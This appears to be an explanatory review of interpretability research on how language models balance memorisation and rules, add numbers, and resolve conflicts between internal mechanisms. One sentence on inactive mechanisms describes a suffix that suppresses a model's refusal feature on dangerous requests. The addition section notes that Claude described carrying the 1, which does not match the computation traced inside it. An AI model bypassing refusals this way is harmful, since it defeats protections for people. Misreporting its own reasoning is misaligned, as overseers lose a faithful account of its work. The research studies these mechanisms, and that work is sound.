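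Evidence from brain damage seemed to favour two mechanisms. One patient produced the right past tense for 69% of irregular verbs but only 20% of regular ones. McClelland and Patterson reply that regular past tenses tend to end in more consonants and are harder to pronounce. Ten other patients had also done better on irregular verbs, but with words matched for difficulty they scored 26% on irregular verbs and 29% on regular ones. (McClelland was defending his own model, of course.)

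The two positions can also be hard to tell apart because, as *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) notes, looking up an irregular form can be redescribed as applying a rule to a very specific context. A network's success does not show how people do the same task. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks' treatment of invented verbs correlated only weakly with people's judgements.

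Du and colleagues' addition network looks more like the single mechanism, because the same neurons contribute to true and false answers. As in "kept", the exception is an adjustment to the regular computation. But "kept" resembles a regular past tense, whereas the false sums shared no digit with the true ones. A network can therefore reuse the regular computation even when the exception looks nothing like the regular answer. There is also some evidence that a pretrained language model uses the same components for regular and irregular verbs. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) reports that several attention heads were involved in every setting it tested, including irregular verbs, and that ablating them made performance drop drastically.

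### When can one network learn both?

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) simplifies the problem so that the answer can be calculated. Each example is a list of $d$ random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the label follows a rule, which is to take the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers, using fixed hidden weights. With probability $\varepsilon$, the label is decided by a coin flip, and the researchers call the example a fact. The learner sees $n = \alpha d$ examples without knowing which are facts. It has to recall the facts and apply the rule to new examples.

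A learner that can only compute a weighted sum of the inputs can't do both well. If it found the rule's exact weights, it would get about half the facts wrong. Farné and colleagues give the learner more capacity with a very wide layer of neurons whose random weights stay fixed, and train only the output weights. In effect, such a learner compares each new input with the training inputs. If $\rho$ is the overlap between two inputs (1 if they are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated), their similarity can be written as:

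$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

The first term is useful for learning the rule and the second for storing facts. With $d$ = 10,000, two unrelated inputs typically have an overlap $\rho$ of about 0.01, so $\rho^2$ is about 0.0001. For an input compared with itself, $\rho^2$ is 1. The learner can therefore use the second term to correct its answer on one fact while barely changing its other answers. The sizes of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$ depend on the neurons' response curve.

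The result also depends on $\lambda$, the strength of a penalty on large weights. A strong penalty makes the learner give up facts. When training minimises the squared error, the penalty that is best for learning the rule is:

$$\lambda_{\text{best}} = \max\{0,\ c\,\mu_1^2 - \mu_\star^2\}, \qquad \text{where } c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

(Zero here stands for a vanishingly small penalty.) Suppose 10% of the examples are facts and $\mu_1$ = 1. Then $c$ is 0.94, and the outcome depends on $\mu_\star^2$:

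| $\mu_\star^2$ | Best penalty for the rule | Facts at that penalty | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | Some lost | As good as this kind of learner can manage |
| 0.94 | 0 | All recalled | Equally good |
| 2 | 0 | All recalled | Worse |

At 0.94, storing all the facts does not worsen performance on the rule. With two rule-following examples for every number in the input list, this learner gets 20.8% of new examples wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method for learning the rule. The ideal balance depends on the share of facts but not on the amount of data. If half the examples are facts, the ideal $\mu_\star^2$ is about 5.3.

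The exact coincidence is specific to squared error. With hinge loss, another common loss, the learner has to do slightly worse on the rule to recall every fact. It also learns the rule more slowly than the best possible method. With plenty of data, quadrupling the number of examples halves its error on the rule rather than cutting it to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the faster rate and still store the facts.

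They also trained ordinary image networks on pictures of cats and dogs with correct labels and 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels. In a four-layer network, the output weights that were best at telling new cats from dogs still gave every car its assigned random label. Cars look very different from cats and dogs, though, so this network could separate facts from rule-governed cases more easily than the learner in the mathematical model.

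### Removing memorised text from a language model

Real language models store far more facts than these networks, and it is hard to see how they do so. A Google DeepMind team could not explain how Pythia looks up athletes' sports. The team gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. It considered whether each such neuron is a weak, independent predictor of the sport, but had no efficient way to search through such hypotheses. If a model stores "went" like this, looking for a "went" neuron probably won't work.

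Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, instead separated weights by how widely the model uses them. *Curvature* measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, curvature is very high in some directions, because a small change there ruins the recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is low when averaged over a lot of text, while it stays high in directions that many inputs rely on.

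The researchers estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens. They then removed the flattest directions from three late MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. The edited model kept very different shares of its original performance on different tasks:

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
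| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. It also reduced accuracy on rare facts far more than on common ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities changed little, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

The edit specifically harmed the model's calculation. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, including "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised such sums, or may calculate them with precise mechanisms that little other text requires. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations, because low average curvature shows only that few inputs depend on a direction. An exact algorithm for addition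 could have curvature as low as a stored quotation's.

Merullo and colleagues also edited an image model they had trained with wrong labels on 10% of its pictures. After the edit, the model gave the memorised wrong label to 3.5% of the mislabelled pictures, down from 82%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. As in the addition network, the model still had much of what it needed to give the right answer. Its accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the memorised labels, or something else the edit removed, had been lowering it.

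Merullo and colleagues could remove a lot of memorised material, even though Du and colleagues found memorised answers entangled with the general computation. These results are compatible if memorising mostly adds small adjustments to components that the network also uses for other inputs, since removing the adjustments would then leave most of the general computation intact. Merullo and colleagues warn that the removal may not be permanent, because further training could bring memorised text back.

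### When memorising damages the rule

Memorising did much more damage in a September 2026 study, *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott trained transformers on an artificial language with 60 words in six categories. The grammar allowed two million equally likely sentences, and the training set contained half of them.

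At first the models improved equally on familiar and unseen sentences. The smallest model stayed close to the performance expected from knowing the grammar alone. The larger ones later assigned familiar sentences higher probabilities than the grammar justified, and got worse on unseen ones. The largest model eventually gave nearly every familiar sentence a higher probability than nearly every unseen one.

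In a related experiment with another artificial language, the researchers gave models invented words whose internal representations lay at the centre of a category. Early in training, the models predicted the right kind of word to follow these invented words. By the end, the largest model no longer did, although it still handled real words from that category fairly well.

These models had no weight decay or other protection against overfitting, which probably contributed. The task also differs from addition, where memorising a false answer to 42 + 58 takes no probability away from the right answer to 87 + 19. In this task, the probabilities of all possible sentences must add up to 1, so a model can make familiar sentences more probable only by taking probability from others, including unseen grammatical ones.

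The gain from memorising was also tiny. A model that had learned only the grammar would give each sentence a probability of one in two million. One that had memorised the training set perfectly would give each training sentence one in a million and each unseen sentence zero. Every sentence in this language follows the grammar, so there are no exceptions to learn.

English verbs have exceptions, so the best solution can be to keep both a rule and some stored forms permanently. A network needs the rule to form the past tense of a new verb, and it needs stored forms to write "went" instead of "goed". More training on the same data doesn't favour dropping either. But if the training data also contains an error such as 42 + 58 = 137, storing it lowers the loss just as storing "went" does, so a network with enough capacity may keep both the genuine exception and the mistake.

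## What does a language model do when it adds two numbers?

Researchers know more about how language models add than about almost anything else these models do. Every sum has one right answer, and researchers can easily test every pair of numbers in a range. Most studies use models that read and write a number such as 158 as a single token, so the model has to find the whole answer in one pass through its layers.

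### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the circuit that produces the answer, they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much probability shifted from 158 towards 38.

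Only a few attention heads mattered. Each copied one of the numbers or the operator to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model then produced the answer. A probe could read the answer only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. When the researchers set everything outside this circuit to its average value, the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the correct answer's logit.

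In each of the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough for the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each one responded to every pair of numbers, and which answers it promoted. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the result leaves a certain remainder, when its digits fit a pattern, or when the two numbers are equal. Some respond to only one of the two numbers, and these often seem to prepare information for later layers instead of promoting an answer.

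An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. A neuron counted as a match if the overlap between its strongest responses and the rule exceeded 0.6, so a matched neuron may follow its rule only loosely.

Two ablation tests support the claim that these rules produce the answers. In the first, the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on questions to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and generally fell less on other questions. The model still answered most of the affected questions correctly because several other rules supported the same answers. In the second test, the researchers removed neurons for the rules that applied to each question. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number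 of randomly chosen important neurons reduced it much less.

On average, more neurons applied to the questions the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, but together they favoured the right answer slightly less strongly. The errors don't seem to come from having too few rules that cover a sum.

Nikankin and colleagues also searched Pythia's saved training checkpoints for an earlier mechanism that the heuristics might have replaced, as circular addition replaces memorised answers in grokking. They found none. The heuristics developed gradually, and removing them ruined accuracy at every checkpoint they examined. But they started at step 23,000 of 143,000, the first checkpoint that was already good at arithmetic, so the model could have used a different mechanism before then.

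"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models use neither robust algorithms nor memorisation. The evidence against memorisation is strong, because the important neurons respond to broad patterns across the roughly 500,000 additions with a result below 1,000. The evidence against an algorithm is weaker, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't show how the neurons' partial results are combined.

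### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In a 2025 article in their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers traced one sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using *features*, units that tend to respond to more recognisable patterns than single neurons do. They then calculated how strongly the features active on the prompt "36 + 59 =" influenced each other and the answer.

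The model works along two routes at once. On one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for "the sum is about 92". On the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate one for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95. (When asked, Claude said it had carried the 1.)

Together, the two routes can give the exact sum, though neither could alone. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the true sum is the nearest number to the estimate with the right last digit. When the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 leads to the correct answer because 95 is the nearest number ending in 5. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is 10 too low.

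The two routes each add to the logits of the possible answers. Suppose the size route adds 8 to the logit of every number from 88 to 97, and the digit route adds 8 to every number ending in 5. Only 95 gets both. If the possible answers run from 0 to 198 and start with equal logits, 95 gets a probability of 99%. If each route adds only 3, the probability of 95 is 36%. It is still the top answer, but small disturbances from elsewhere in the network could change that. This may be why Nikankin and colleagues found that errors were associated with smaller additions to the correct answer's logit rather than with missing rules.

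The digit route relies on something memorised. Features such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" act as entries in a table of one-digit sums, and the researchers explain why the model needs them. A neuron adds up its inputs and responds if the total exceeds a threshold. Call the total for a pair of digits $f$. Because the two digits contribute separately:

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A simple neuron adds a contribution from each digit and responds when the total is above a threshold. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same digits appear in the same positions. If the neuron responds to every pair with a sum of 5, the first two totals are above the threshold, so at least one of the other two must be as well. The neuron therefore also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which means no single neuron of this kind can detect "the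 sum is 5" directly from the digits. The model first has to recognise particular combinations and then group those that give the same sum.

To check the two routes, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the digit route but left the size route mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Reversing the size features did not affect the digit route.

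The model also uses the same table entry outside arithmetic exercises. According to a companion article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the year of the volume is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

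The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but they also feed into a further calculation. Other features promote this calculation when the expression contains a multiplication, and the model correctly answers 27.

Claude uses both a memorised table and a rough estimate in a single sum, and together they give the right answer over a much wider range than either would alone.

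### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the computation as an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, nearly the same models as Nikankin and colleagues, but began with how the models represent numbers. They found that nine quantities could describe most of what matters about a number $a$ for addition:

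$$h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{with } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first quantity gives the number's position on a straight line. The others give its position on four circles, which return to the start after 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps respectively. The matrix $C$ converts these quantities into entries in the residual stream. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix.

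To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and then patched in a representation of the original number. Patching in GPT-J's own internal values raised the logit of the original answer by 8.3, while patching in only the nine-part helix raised it by 7.2. A standard statistical summary with nine parts raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial by 3.1. On some other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

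In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the Clock algorithm, the circular addition that small networks learn.

If the four clocks count equally, we can calculate how well they separate the right answer to 36 + 59 from others:

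| Answer | Clock of 2 | Clock of 5 | Clock of 10 | Clock of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The clock of 100 gives 95 and 94 nearly the same score, but the smaller clocks separate them. The strongest competing answer is 85, because it gets the maximum score on all three small clocks. The small clocks determine the last digit and the large one gives a rough size, much like the split in Claude.

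Kantamneni and Tegmark show that certain layers turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, but they could not isolate how, and this crucial step is still unobserved. They suspect that the layers use the standard trigonometric formulas for adding angles. They also say the Clock may be "one method of an ensemble", since the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. All three models make mistakes when adding numbers up to 99. Llama got 98% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77%.

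### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It doesn't count around a clock of 12, the obvious method for a model that adds numbers on clocks, even though it represents the months in a circle.

The model adds using clocks suited to decimal numbers, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. For questions that look at most twelve months ahead, the sum must lie between 2 and 24. When the sum is 14, the clock with period 2 shows that it is even, and the clock with period 5 shows that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Only 4, 14 and 24 fit both. The clock with period 20 shows 14, which rules out 4 and 24 because it would show 4 for either of them.

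Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between tasks. They found a small set of directions in the residual stream that carried the result, and copied only those. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The reverse patch, from the question about August into an ordinary addition, made it answer 14. Across the months, this reverse patch gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. The model also produced different numbers for 9 and 21, which a representation of the sum modulo 12 could not have distinguished, since both mean September.

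The 60% includes a strange error, in which the model answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit when it counts months. The clocks can't supply that digit. Their periods all divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every clock.

Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, make most of the layer's contribution to sums and to calculations with months, weekdays and hours. Ablating them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the MLP cut it only to 86%. Two of the 28 track whether a number is odd or even. Without those two, the model gave less probability to the right month and more to the neighbouring ones. A clock of 10 gives a number's last digit, which already determines whether the number is odd or even, so the two neurons mainly make the model more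 certain of an answer that other neurons also support.

The model can compute the right sum and still name the wrong month. For example, Llama gives the wrong answer when asked which month comes twenty months after October. October is month 10, so the sum is 30, which corresponds to June. When the researchers patched activations from month questions Llama had answered incorrectly into addition problems, it produced the right sum for the month question 63% of the time. In those cases, the error came from converting the sum to a month, a step the researchers did not analyse. They also tested only forward counting in this one model, so questions like "four months before July" may work differently.

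Llama also could not do modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24 when asked explicitly, even though it can answer questions about months that amount to adding modulo 12.

### Do the same neurons work for word problems and code?

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy on multiplication depended heavily on the format. Llama-3-8B got 97% right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems. The smallest model got 73% in code and 21% in symbols.

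The researchers ranked the important neurons separately for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance when the researchers averaged out the other neurons in the later MLPs. Removing the shared neurons instead quickly destroyed performance. These tests left the attention heads and earlier layers unchanged, so the model could still find the numbers and the operation differently depending on the format.

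They then took calculations that a model got right as code or as a word problem but wrong when written in symbols. For each one, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

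Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. These neurons produce the answer in the later layers, so copying their activity from a successful run probably copies the right answer too. That would fix the output even if the original error happened much earlier, for instance when the model read the word problem. The experiment does show that the shared neurons can determine the output in every format once they have the right activity.

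It is less clear whether each neuron does the same job in every format. Only 31% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, though the figure for addition was 54% and partial agreement was much more common. Knowing that a model has the neurons to multiply correctly is therefore not enough to predict that it will, because the wording of the question affects whether those neurons become active in the right way.

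### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Comparing quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m tests whether a model combines a number and a unit exactly. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* uses logarithms to measure how close a comparison is. In this example, the ratio of 110 to 1.2 is about 92, and its base-10 logarithm is 1.96, which favours the first length. The ratio of a metre to a centimetre is 100, and its logarithm is 2, which favours the second. The difference is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

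All seven models in the study, from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, were accurate when this margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero. Any imprecise method could produce that pattern, so the researchers compared how well simple formulas predicted how strongly a model preferred one quantity to the other. In close comparisons of metric lengths, a formula that used only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76% of the variation in one Qwen model's preferences, while the true margin explained only 2%.

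Adding the exact sizes of the two differences gives the right answer every time. But when the researchers used those exact sizes in their formula, it explained just 6% of the variation in close cases. The model's preferences followed the direction of each difference much more closely than its size, and for 110 cm and 1.2 m the two directions conflict.

When the researchers altered the model's internal values, they could steer its answers more reliably through the two differences than through each object's length on a common scale. This supports the idea that the model compares numbers with numbers and units with units. It is weaker evidence that these comparisons are approximate, because the researchers predicted each new answer by adding the two differences exactly.

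According to the study, heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model, and its methods can't rule out exact computation. The study does not claim to have found the model's actual procedure. A Qwen model trained to reason in writing often converted the units explicitly, though in easy cases it sometimes just wrote that one quantity was obviously larger.

### One computation or several?

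Much of the apparent conflict over addition comes from describing the same components in different ways. Nikankin and colleagues would say a neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 implements a remainder heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues would place it on a clock of 10, and both descriptions can be right. Anthropic's researchers likewise regard the features they found as broadly consistent with the bag of heuristics, and also as high- and low-precision versions of the clocks.

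The descriptions don't match completely. Clocks are a poor description of some features Anthropic found, including those for sums that begin with certain digits and one that promotes "simple" numbers such as 360. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the clocks are only part of a more complex mechanism. The later studies also found more order than the word "bag" suggests. Claude looks up pairs of digits before it represents their sum, and Llama finds 14 before it finds February. The size and digit routes complement each other, and the neurons for odd and even largely duplicate information from other neurons.

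The individual pieces are heuristics. A neuron for "ends in 5", for example, contributes nothing about the size of the sum. Whether the pieces together make an algorithm depends on the range of sums they get right. On the two-digit sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested, Llama comes close, with 98% accuracy, but GPT-J, with 80.5%, does not.

The design of transformers doesn't rule out an exact method. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add multi-digit whole numbers, and report that they fully verified its algorithm, including the rare cases. That network learned addition as a specialised task, whereas a language model learns it from general text.

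Longer numbers would be a better test of the language models, because the studies of Llama, GPT-J and Pythia used only numbers that fit in one token, at most about 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models which read one digit at a time might work differently, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect such models to need additional algorithms to put the digits together. To add 2,417 and 3,885, a Llama model also has to join several tokens and carry between them. These experiments don't show how it does that, or whether the 28 neurons would help.

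## Which mechanism decides the answer when they disagree?

Suppose a model has to choose between answers A and B, and B is right. Three mechanisms contribute, with invented numbers. A memorised answer adds 2.0 to the logit of A, a heuristic adds another 1.5 to A, and an algorithm adds 3.0 to B. If nothing else favours either answer, the probability of A is:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(3.5-3.0)}} = 0.62$$

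The algorithm makes the largest single contribution, but A is still the more likely answer. Rewording the question so that it no longer activates the heuristic lowers A's logit to 2.0. B then becomes the more likely answer, with a probability of 0.73, although the algorithm's contribution has not changed.

| Change | Logit of A | Logit of B | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.0 | A (0.62) |
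| Heuristic not activated | 2.0 | 3.0 | B (0.73) |
| Algorithm not activated | 3.5 | 0 | A (0.97) |
| Algorithm's contribution 50% larger | 3.5 | 4.5 | B (0.73) |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it gets every question like the first row wrong and every question like the second row right. A modest change in logits can therefore move accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish four ways a model can contain a sound mechanism and still give a wrong answer. The input may not activate the mechanism, the model may activate it but misapply it, other mechanisms may outweigh it, or the model may have too little computation to finish.

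### Mechanisms that stay inactive

Queloz and Beckmann give the example of arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B, which activate only for certain calculations. This shows that useful components are inactive on most inputs. But it is weak evidence that the inactivity causes mistakes, because the model's wrong answers don't seem to come from too few neurons applying.

Refusals are a clearer case. Adding a certain suffix to a dangerous request can suppress a feature that normally triggers the model's refusal. The model refuses the same request without the suffix, so it must have the refusal mechanism.

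### An accurate map and a lost taxi

The best-studied case of a model misapplying a sound mechanism is the taxi model that contained an accurate map of Manhattan but produced routes implying impossible streets. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The models never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The model with the accurate map learned from random walks through the city.

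In the hardest test, the researchers replaced 75% of the model's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, and the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 51%. A few random slips probably don't explain the impossible streets in the map they had drawn from the model's routes. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

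In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy from the random-walk model's internal values. To test for streets, they added the direction for one intersection to the residual stream, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

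They also tested whether the model uses this map by changing the taxi's position in the model's internal representation. The old and new intersections were both one turn from the destination but needed different turns. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the right turn for the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when the researchers used random intersections instead.

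The model can lose track of the taxi because it represents thousands of intersections with a list of 1,600 numbers, so the directions that represent them overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make a different intersection the most active one, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal only there. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had already made 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in rides like the training rides, but 5.4% of those in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. These errors are not random, which may be why their check with random errors produced a better map.

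Many slips do no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions, so a turn chosen for the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one. The model also reads its position from several earlier steps, which helps it recover.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Poor localisation therefore causes some of the failures, but over a quarter of the detour routes still failed. In 24% of the illegal moves, the signal for the correct intersection was still the strongest, but the weaker signals for wrong intersections together favoured an illegal turn.

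The reanalysis also doesn't overturn the original conclusion for every taxi model. In the two models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections with the same accuracy. Those models almost never completed a detour route, and the original conclusion may well be right for them. A model can fail on detours either because it has no good map or because it has lost its place on an accurate one.

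### Closing parentheses

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. They gave seven models lines of code such as `print(str(str(str(123`, which needs four closing parentheses. Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it only has to choose the right token. All seven models succeeded when the line needed one or two parentheses, but the four GPT-2 models failed every time it needed four.

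The researchers applied the final readout to each attention head and neuron separately to see which of the four tokens it favoured. Most of the accurate components were accurate on only one of the task's four versions, each of which has a different number of parentheses. Of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, 38 reached 70% accuracy on one version, three on two versions, one on three, and none on all four. Many components raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. CodeLlama-7B had one head that was almost always right on all four versions, while the whole model averaged 96% accuracy.

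Rai and colleagues then multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. The model still got one and two right, so the change had not simply made it prefer longer tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to raise accuracy to about 100%.

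The jump from 0% to 100% may overstate the change inside the model, because the models always gave their top-scoring token. The researchers also used correct answers to choose the heads, and every prompt followed the same template. The result shows that GPT-2 XL's heads already carried enough information to choose the right token, but not that the model contained a complete algorithm for counting parentheses, since no head was reliable on all four versions.

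Amplification didn't always work. GPT-2 Small still failed on four parentheses after the researchers amplified 60 heads, and they could not explain why. GPT-2 XL scored 0% on addition both before and after they amplified 30 heads, as we would expect if it had no usable addition mechanism.

### When logic and common knowledge disagree

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, provided there are any canines. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models to judge whether such arguments, called syllogisms, were valid. Qwen2.5-32B, answering without written reasoning, judged this share correctly:

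| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 100% | 61% |
| **Invalid argument** | 68% | 98% |

Queloz and Beckmann explain this kind of bias as interference, in which mechanisms that respond to content outweigh a circuit for logical form. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) describe that circuit in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, which studies how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C". Some early attention heads find the previous "A are" and copy what came next, which favours the wrong answer, B. A head in layer 11 uses the repetition of B to lower B's score. Later heads copy C to the final position, and C's score rises above B's.

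Kim and colleagues found that this circuit was still necessary when they replaced the letters with words. If the premises were true, the circuit was also largely sufficient without the other attention heads. It was not sufficient when the premises were false, such as "all people are blond", and they suggest that heads carrying common knowledge interfere with it. But switching off the other heads left the right answer's lead below its normal level, when it should have increased the lead if those heads were merely outweighing the circuit. On balance, the other heads therefore seem to have been helping.

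A second experiment is better evidence of interference. In "All pilots are people. All people are blond", changing "pilots" to another word should not affect the choice between "people" and "blond". With real words, changing the subject reduced the right answer's lead by an average of 0.66 logits, while with letters the average change was zero. However, the effect varied widely between examples, and not every model did worse on false premises: Pythia-410M got 51% of syllogisms with false premises right and 40% of those with true ones.

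In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the bias. They averaged a model's internal values over syllogisms it had judged correctly, subtracted the average over those it had misjudged, and used the difference as a steering direction. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose from 58% to 74%. In the 3B version, no fixed steering strength helped, because steering one way improved accuracy on valid arguments and steering the other way improved it on invalid ones.

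They therefore chose the direction separately for each argument. A classifier compared the model's internal values with stored examples, estimated whether the argument was valid, and steered the model accordingly. This raised the 3B model's accuracy from 78% to 93%. The method pushes the model towards the classifier's estimate, so the 93% may mostly measure how accurate the classifier is. But the classifier's only information about each argument came from the model's internal values, so those values must have contained information about validity that the model's answers didn't fully reflect.

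Bertolazzi and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that the model represents validity and truth in partly the same way. In the later layers, they found one direction that separated "valid" from "invalid" judgements and another that separated "true" from "false". The similarity of the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. At 0.5, a signal that the conclusion is true also acts as a half-strength signal that the argument is valid. Adding the truth direction could flip a model's judgement of validity, and models with more similar directions tended to be more biased.

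On this account, the model doesn't have to contain a separate, correct answer that something else outweighs. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because it was about as high when the models reasoned in writing, even though this greatly reduced the bias.

### Recalled facts against facts in the prompt

Some of the earliest work on such conflicts used simple facts. If a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where it is, a model can copy "Rome" from the prompt or recall "Paris". In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed tracing how one mechanism comes to dominate the other, whereas most research had examined each on its own. They tracked the scores of the two answers through the model and changed how strongly it attended to particular words. Changing the attention at certain positions effectively controlled a mechanism's strength.

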